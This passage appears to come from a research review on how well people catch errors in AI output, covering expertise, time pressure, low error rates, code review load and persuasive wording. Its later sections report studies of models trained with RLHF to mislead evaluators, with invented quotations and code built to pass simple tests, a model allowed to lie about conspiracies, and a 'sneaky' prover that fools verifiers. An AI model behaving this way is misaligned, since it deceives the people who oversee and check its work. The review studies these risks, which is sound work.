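Seniority improves error detection most clearly when the senior person has spent years on the exact task. Very experienced radiologists, who read images all day, resisted false suggestions best. In the Jost study, programming experience had a modest effect on security. Elsewhere, rank predicted little. Residents matched attending physicians at proofreading, senior engineers in the Bappy study showed little visible advantage, and each error in the MedStar simulation's drafts got past most of the fully qualified doctors. A possible reason is that a senior engineer or family doctor may have seen a particular flaw only a few times in a long career.

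Knowing the specific kind of error matters more directly, as with MD5, but it is not enough. Engineers in Bappy's study overlooked security risks they knew about. Scientists in Kim's sometimes lacked the knowledge to check a statistical claim, and sometimes had the skill to check code but not the time or inclination.

The evidence that expertise improves error detection is weakest for familiarity with AI output. The Russell study tested frequent ChatGPT users only on recognizing AI-written text, and an overview of GPT-4 did not help the BCG consultants with the brand case. Familiarity can also increase trust, as in Dratsch's study, where readers saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

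Of the kinds of expertise that might help people catch errors, the ability to do the task unaided has the best support, except when answers are easy to check, as with anagrams. When CORA was wrong, the only dermatology doctors who got the right answer were those who had reached it beforehand. But doctors who had been right beforehand gave up about a third of those answers, and the inexperienced readers of the brain scans abandoned readings that were as good as their seniors'. An evaluator with her own answer can notice that the machine's differs, but she still has to decide that the machine is wrong.

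None of these studies measured all four kinds of expertise in the same people, so some of the effect attributed to seniority may come from skills that senior people tend to have. An experiment could separate them by having everyone do the task alone first, as in the CORA and brain scan studies, and testing what each person knew about the planted errors only after the main task, so that the questions didn't reveal the errors.

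## How the time available changes detection

Someone who knows how to find an error may not have time to look for it. In the Delaware case, the local lawyer presumably knew how to look up a citation, but he received his colleagues' brief at the last minute. A time limit lowers detection because people check fewer items and check each one less thoroughly.

Suppose a filing has 30 citations, three of them invented, and the reader has time to check five at random. She misses the problem completely only if all five come from the 27 real citations. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, her chance of catching at least one invented case is

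1 − C(27, 5) / C(30, 5) = 1 − 80,730 / 142,506 ≈ 43%

With time for ten checks, her chance of catching at least one of the three rises to 72%, and with time for 15 it reaches 89%. Catching one gives her a reason to check the other citations too. Her chance of finding all three in the first five checks is only about one in 400.

She could also work twice as fast and check ten citations in the same time. If a hurried check exposes an invented case half the time, her chance of catching at least one is again about 43%. Working faster therefore helps only if the quick check catches more than half of what the thorough one would. That is likely for invented cases, which a quick search exposes, but not for real cases that a filing misstates.

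### Reading with a 45-second limit

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) compared hurried and unhurried readers on the same questions in *QuALITY*, a reading test for language models. They paid freelance writers to compose multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Five people answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for key words, and five more seconds to choose an answer.

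The hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who read the whole text without a time limit gave the accepted answer 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, because their own votes helped decide which answer was accepted. But on a sample of the questions, the majority vote of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time.

The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, because the writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most of the hurried readers got wrong. The experiment also tested comprehension rather than error detection, since the readers did not have to judge whether someone else's answer was correct.

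The researchers included some questions that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line, and the hurried readers got 83.8% of those right. The time limit lowered accuracy much more on questions that required understanding the whole text. This suggests that a deadline most affects checks that need the same understanding, such as checking a misstated court decision. The hurried readers' accuracy rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had learned better ways to search.

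### AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hurried people accept more bad advice. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens based on their symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an effective but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw on-screen timers, including a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

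| AI advice | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Faulty advice followed, no timer | Faulty advice followed, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 44 | | | 66% | 51% |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

The share of faulty advice that people followed is close to a miss rate, although some of that advice recommended the second-best medicine, which earned half marks. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, time pressure raised this share from 41% to 59%. The average score fell by only three points, partly because most of the advice was good. A hospital that judged a faster schedule by average accuracy could overlook a large rise in accepted errors.

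An earlier experiment with 159 people did not find a significant rise (51% to 56%). Swaroop and colleagues had switched the timers on and off for each participant, and people who had worked under a timer kept working at the same speed after it disappeared. The puzzles also differ from professional work, since all the information was on the screen and nobody had relevant experience.

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them follow the AI less. Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer they have first. If so, deadlines are most dangerous when someone starts from an AI draft, as the doctors in the MedStar simulation did.

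A longer deadline may also help less when an AI has already supplied the material. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer over polluted water. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability, and some could question GPT-4o about them. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began without the chatbot, but did little for those who had it from the start. The researchers measured essay quality and recall. They found no cases of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their own tests, so participants may have had few errors to catch.

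### Time spent on unfamiliar code

Few experiments have given people different amounts of time to review the same AI-written code or text. "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used limits of 3 and 10 minutes for different tasks, so its results can't show how more time would have changed detection.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, recorded how long people chose to spend. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know while programming that they would be asked to do this.

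| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People spent twice as long on the unfamiliar code as on their own and still found fewer errors. Correct lines wrongly marked as errors made up 12.7% of their marks on unfamiliar code, compared with 2.4% on their own. (The unfamiliar code had five errors and the others four, so the comparison isn't exact.) Writing with the chatbot was faster, but checking the result took up some of the time saved.

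Participants decided for themselves when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show how a deadline would have affected detection. The third row of the table is the closest match for a programmer reviewing code that an AI agent wrote alone. If she has only two minutes, she will probably find less than the 66.9% that participants found in four.

### When errors become rare

Even with enough time, people may stop looking carefully if they seldom find anything, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues first examined it. Participants searched images for a target, and their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

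Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives one explanation, that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so sooner. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in the searcher's threshold for reporting a target. Lowering that threshold would lead to fewer misses but more false alarms.

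Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough to improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Detection improved only with a series of short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

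Better language models make fewer errors, so people who check their work could become much less likely to catch the ones that remain. In the citation tests by Liu and colleagues, early versions of ChatGPT invented about one citation in four, and the best later versions about one in 80. A lawyer who has looked up 60 citations in a row and found them all real may not look up the next one.

If readers missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's searchers missed targets, better models would still leave fewer errors uncaught. In 200 outputs, a model that is wrong half the time makes 100 errors, and readers who miss 7% of them miss seven. A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes two errors, and readers who miss 30% of them miss 0.6 on average. The number of errors falls 50-fold, but the number of uncaught errors falls only about 12-fold.

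It is uncertain whether readers of AI-written text and code behave this way, because the experiments in these papers used letters, X-rays, skin lesions and road hazards. A searcher usually recognises a weapon once she looks at it, whereas a reader can look straight at a false sentence and believe it. The MedStar and lung pathology studies offer only conflicting hints, and neither varied the error rate. A direct test would give two similar groups of readers the same kind of AI answers, with errors in half of the answers for one group and in one of every 50 for the other.

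### A company that doubled its output

AI also puts pressure on reviewers by giving them more to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before the team adopts it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

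| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers skipped more of them and seem to have looked less closely at the rest. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing, so the figures don't show how much less attention each change received.

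Reviewers did not treat AI-written changes more casually than others. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The thinner review seems to have come from the overall volume.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments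 on average than those written by people.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written ones. They warn that such results can reverse depending on reasonable choices of method, such as whether the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer or as someone checking her own work.

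### What a flat revert rate can show

With less human review, more errors should reach the finished program unless the AI tools or better code made up for it. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in reverts, which undo earlier changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The share that the company merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, but the merge rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient.

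A steady revert rate is reasonable evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, since a team would quickly undo changes that broke the product. It is much weaker evidence about the detection rate. Suppose 10% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them, so four of every 100 changes add an error to the program. If better tools halve the errors to 5% but hurried reviewers catch only 20%, four of every 100 changes still add an error, so the revert rate could stay the same even though the detection rate fell by two-thirds.

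A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. Many vulnerabilities are never reverted, and other faults may take longer to appear than the few months between the busiest part of the study and its end. Teams also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

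In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. But this check counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it missed repairs by colleagues. Unlike Yang and colleagues, He and colleagues had no data on individual files, so they could not trace repairs back to the faulty lines. They conclude that they cannot rule out hidden defects or code that has become harder to maintain.

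In the same estimates, a smaller share of changes were reverts, but developers made so many more changes that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. They therefore had more failed changes to deal with.

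## Whether fluent wording and training for approval hide errors

Time and knowledge help readers only if they see a reason to use them, and they rarely find one in clumsy writing any more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), people checked answers from four language models and marked only about 1% for grammar or spelling mistakes. Nearly all the answers, true or false, were fluent in that sense. Experiments on wording therefore vary other features, such as how confident an answer sounds, how long it is and whether its argument is coherent.

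Fluent wording and training for approval could make readers more lenient towards every answer, right or wrong, which would change only their threshold for accepting one. Polished wording could also remove clues that separate wrong answers from right ones, such as a contradiction between two sentences, and that would lower readers' sensitivity (d′). A warning can make readers stricter, but it can't restore missing clues.

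### Confident and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues tested tone by adding a hidden instruction to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In one instruction they told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another to be cautious and uncertain, as if the subject were unfamiliar. Workers from the recruitment site Prolific, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

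| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | Answers with a factual error, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, they would have caught only about 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious group, 21% in the ordinary group and 9% in the assertive group.

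Those shares are rough. The researchers checked 300 answers across five instructions and excluded refusals, and their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. They also acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. They used the most common verdict among several workers for each answer, so they did not count an error that only one worker noticed.

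The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false, so correctness varied along with tone. Without a false alarm rate, the experiment can't show whether the assertive tone made workers worse at telling errors from correct claims or only less likely to flag anything as an error.

Two more instructions asked for simple words or technical language. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the technical ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Technical language therefore did little to hide factual errors, and the effect of tone seems to come specifically from confidence.

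Workers also overlooked repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to spot. The researchers found it in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the workers found it in 1.2%. For answers without an instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. The 10.5% is only about six answers, but the gap suggests that the workers read confident answers less critically, as well as lacking facts to check them against.

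In another test that fits this explanation, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers beside requests they didn't belong to. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although moving an answer to another request can't change either. The researchers suspect that people form a general opinion of an answer first and then let it affect their judgement of each kind of error. This habit would also lead people to judge confident answers more leniently.

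### The same answer with a longer explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation. They used difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They chose questions with a mix of high and low model confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

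Participants read a question and an explanation and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely mainly on the explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

In the second, 179 people saw explanations that varied across three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Because the answer itself stayed the same, this result is cleaner evidence about wording than the experiment on tone. If length raises trust in right and wrong answers alike, it makes readers more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart.

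Wording can also help readers judge answers. Before a language model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible one, which users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations whose tone matched that probability, with doubtful wording for answers the model had rated unlikely to be right and confident wording for the others. People then estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be correct, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But such wording can only be as good as the model's probabilities, so it would give no warning about an error that the model had rated likely to be right.

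### An argument for the wrong verdict

Participants in that experiment had almost nothing to check the explanations against. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with evidence that people could read for themselves. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a collection of statements about Wikipedia articles that people had written to fool others.

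The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the others also saw one of the following: ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, or the paragraphs together with the explanation. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, used the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

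On average, people who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs (73%) and well above people who saw only the claims (59%). They were also faster, taking one minute per claim compared with two and a half for people who read the paragraphs. But the results differed between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong.

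| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT's case for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

People who read a wrong explanation agreed with it 65% of the time, and they did worse than people who had no help. The last two columns are calculated from the averages in the table and count any judgement that contradicted ChatGPT's verdict as a rejection, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

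All four groups with some kind of help had a similar d′, between about 0.7 and 1.0, a small range for groups of 16 people. Their thresholds for agreeing differed much more. The explanation seems to have made readers much more willing to agree, but not much worse than the Wikipedia readers at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

The group that saw both sides was stricter with ChatGPT's verdicts. They caught 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 35% for the group with the plain explanation, but they also rejected 27% of the right ones, compared with 13%. Since ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, their overall accuracy works out at about 69%, lower than with the plain explanation. ChatGPT could also write a plausible case for a false claim. One claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument also stated that he was third,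 and some people believed it.

When the explanation was wrong, adding the Wikipedia paragraphs did not help significantly. Readers who had both spent at least as long on each claim as those who had only the paragraphs, but were right less often (43% of the time, compared with 54%).

Si and colleagues also asked people why they accepted or rejected ChatGPT's explanations. Those who accepted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. The most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself, which made up about 41% of the reasons given.

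In one such case, ChatGPT assessed the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A reader noticed that the explanation agreed with the claim. She could catch the error without knowing anything about Hughes because the answer contradicted itself. If the explanation had matched the verdict, she would have had nothing to notice.

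The experiment does not isolate the effect of fluency, because Si and colleagues did not compare polished explanations with clumsy ones. The 65% combines the effect of good writing with the effect of being given a verdict. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A newer model would probably give fewer wrong verdicts on these claims, and it might contradict itself less often when it was wrong.

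### Long answers with many references

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examines how people judge answers from newer chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Three researchers in communication technology rated the answers in three rounds. They knew the study was evaluating chatbots, so they had good reason to be critical.

The evaluators tended to take longer answers and more references as signs of quality. They sometimes gave good marks to answers whose sources were out of date, irrelevant or impossible to open, and one evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. The evaluators rarely objected to irrelevant extra detail. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's chatbot wrote 386, and Oliveira and colleagues found that quality did not rise with length.

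The last round used questions about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers regard this list as misleading speculation, and none of the three evaluators reported it. It is debatable whether the evaluators missed an error, since the answer began by correcting the question. The study had three evaluators and gave no detection rates, so it is better evidence of which cues people use than of how often those cues mislead them. The cues match what Steyvers and colleagues found about length in a controlled experiment.

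Persuasion research has also examined whether false arguments are weaker than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

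The models substantially changed people's beliefs both when they argued for a conspiracy theory and when they argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Participants were not looking for errors, so the experiment didn't directly measure how often people catch them, but the results suggest that false arguments from recent models don't reliably sound worse than true ones.

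### What raters reward

If people prefer confident, detailed answers and overlook the errors in them, training on their preferences could make errors harder to see. Hosking and colleagues tested part of this idea. They asked one group of workers to mark ten kinds of error in a set of answers, and another group to give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and errors in restating the user's own material, lowered it much less.

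Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This may be because good answers come across as more assertive. But when the researchers instructed the models to be assertive, scores rose slightly, and when they instructed them to be cautious, scores were the lowest. People also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. The programmers in Kabir's study seem to have judged similarly, since some of them liked ChatGPT's wrong answers for their polite and thorough style.

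Hosking and colleagues then compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere models trained on preference scores by a different method. At the same quality score, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive. As the researchers acknowledge, this is weak evidence about RLHF because the models also differed in many other ways.

Workers who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than the scores of workers who rated only quality. A developer who wants a reward model to favor accurate answers could therefore ask raters about facts before asking which answer they prefer, though this would only help with errors the raters can find.

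### Miss rates before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the most direct test of whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained two small models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. Each evaluator saw a given question only once and didn't know which version of the model had answered it.

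One task used the long stories and articles from the *QuALITY* reading test. The model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the text in front of them. The other task used programming puzzles. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved the puzzle, and they could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks were paid more for correct verdicts.

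For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from a public website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

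| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

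Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate (their "false positive rate") only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. They counted "unsure" as a rejection of the output, which gives lower miss rates than a stricter count would. Nahar and colleagues scored "unsure" the opposite way.

People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. On the reading task with the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing at random between the two answers.

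The programming figures also suggest that the evaluators lost sensitivity and did not just become more lenient. Leniency alone would have led them to approve more correct programs as well as more wrong ones, and each extra correct program approved would have reduced the number of wrong verdicts. But approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed about the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In Si's experiment, by contrast, the explanations mainly affected the threshold.

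Lower effort doesn't explain why evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result didn't come from a few careless people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training, depending on the setting. After a practice round, the researchers had dropped 10 of 45 recruits for the reading task and 10 of 20 for the programming task, partly for agreeing with everything or for careless testing. A less selected group might have missed more errors.

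### How the errors became harder to see

Before training, the reading model often argued inconsistently for its wrong answers. In one case it defended one option in detail and then made points that supported the other, and the evaluator noticed. After training, it argued for its chosen answer throughout. Both versions made up quotations, but the early ones were sometimes nonsensical, while the later ones included a passage full of economic statistics that persuaded an evaluator to agree. Si's readers had caught wrong explanations mainly by noticing self-contradictions, and in this study training removed many of those contradictions.

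Evaluators of the programs usually began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, but its programs also had fewer named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. Many of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One evaluator was certain a program was correct after it passed four of his tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests. The program that the earlier version of the model wrote for the same puzzle failed his first test and every test in the full set.

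This result follows fairly directly from rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests, because it learned to satisfy simple tests and people wrote simple tests. The experiment is a reasonable stand-in for training on the approval of people who check code with simple tests, but the programming model learned from tests and never from human ratings.

### A model that could not see the story

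Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on these experiments but found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut each story off after 482 tokens, the word fragments that models read, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o compared both versions of the stories and judged that in 86% to 88% of the examples, the shortened text no longer contained enough to answer the question.

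The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. Because the trained model usually couldn't determine the answer either, training could improve only its persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

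The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model and a corrected setup. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas they had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. In a further run, the researchers kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. The model learned little and did about as well as guessing, but, unlike the older model's, its accuracy did not fall while its reward rose.

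Wen and colleagues defended the design by saying that they left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate real supervision, in which people have no time to check every answer against a long document. They added that judges in earlier experiments had not seen whole stories either, and that popular training software commonly shortens long texts. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in those earlier experiments had other information to help them. The objection is fair against Wen and colleagues' claim to have used standard practice, because a developer who noticed that the model could see only a tenth of the text would normally fix it.

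The correction covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the reading task with the other reward, although they expect it to have the same fault. On the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how much of that result these problems explain.

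They also did not repeat the human study, so its measurements of people stand. Evaluators with three or ten minutes approved many more wrong outputs from these trained models than from the untrained ones, while trying at least as hard. The claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect has lost most of its support. The reading results now show what happens when a model learns to please a judge who can't check the facts. Some human raters are in that position, for instance when an answer depends on a long document they have no time to read, but the experiment can't show how common this is in commercial training. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

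Nobody has measured how often evaluators accept the corrected model's wrong answers. If they accept 70%, as they did after the original, faulty training, about 20 of the corrected model's 28 errors per 100 answers would get past them. The untrained model made about 48 errors per 100 answers, and about 22 would get past evaluators at the 47% rate at which they missed its errors. After the faulty training, about 35 of 50 would. The comparison is rough because it mixes two experiments, but it suggests that RLHF could make each remaining error harder to catch and still let slightly fewer errors through.

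### Training for answers that people can check

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correctness, the models became more accurate and the miss rate rose much less. People judged these outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

The reading result is less encouraging than the lower miss rate suggests. Training did not reward the model for writing good arguments, and evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". Counting "unsure" as a rejection lowered the miss rate, but it would also have counted against right answers. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

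A model trained only to be right may therefore do little to help people check its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a method to address this. They call an output legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. Legible answers are usually fluent, but a fluent answer can still be hard to check, as was the reading model's well-argued case with invented quotations.

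Their training uses two kinds of language model. A small model called the verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Another model, the prover, writes the solutions, and in each round the researchers train it in one of two roles. They reward a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

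Kirchner and colleagues then had people check the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. So training against a small model made the work easier or harder for people to check, depending on what the researchers rewarded. The reading model in Wen's experiment fell between the two roles, since it earned reward for any argument the judge liked, whether its answer was right or wrong.

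The helpful prover improved during training, so unless people saw the same share of wrong solutions at every stage, some of their gain in accuracy could have come from approving solutions that were more often right, with no change in their ability to find the faulty ones. The fall in accuracy with the sneaky prover is harder to explain away, and it agrees with what Wen and colleagues observed.

The method also requires a reliable way to tell which solutions are correct when training the verifier. Tests can provide this for programs, and known answers can provide it for mathematics. For a reply to a patient or a recommendation to a client, the developer would often have only people's opinions, which confident wording and extra length can sway.
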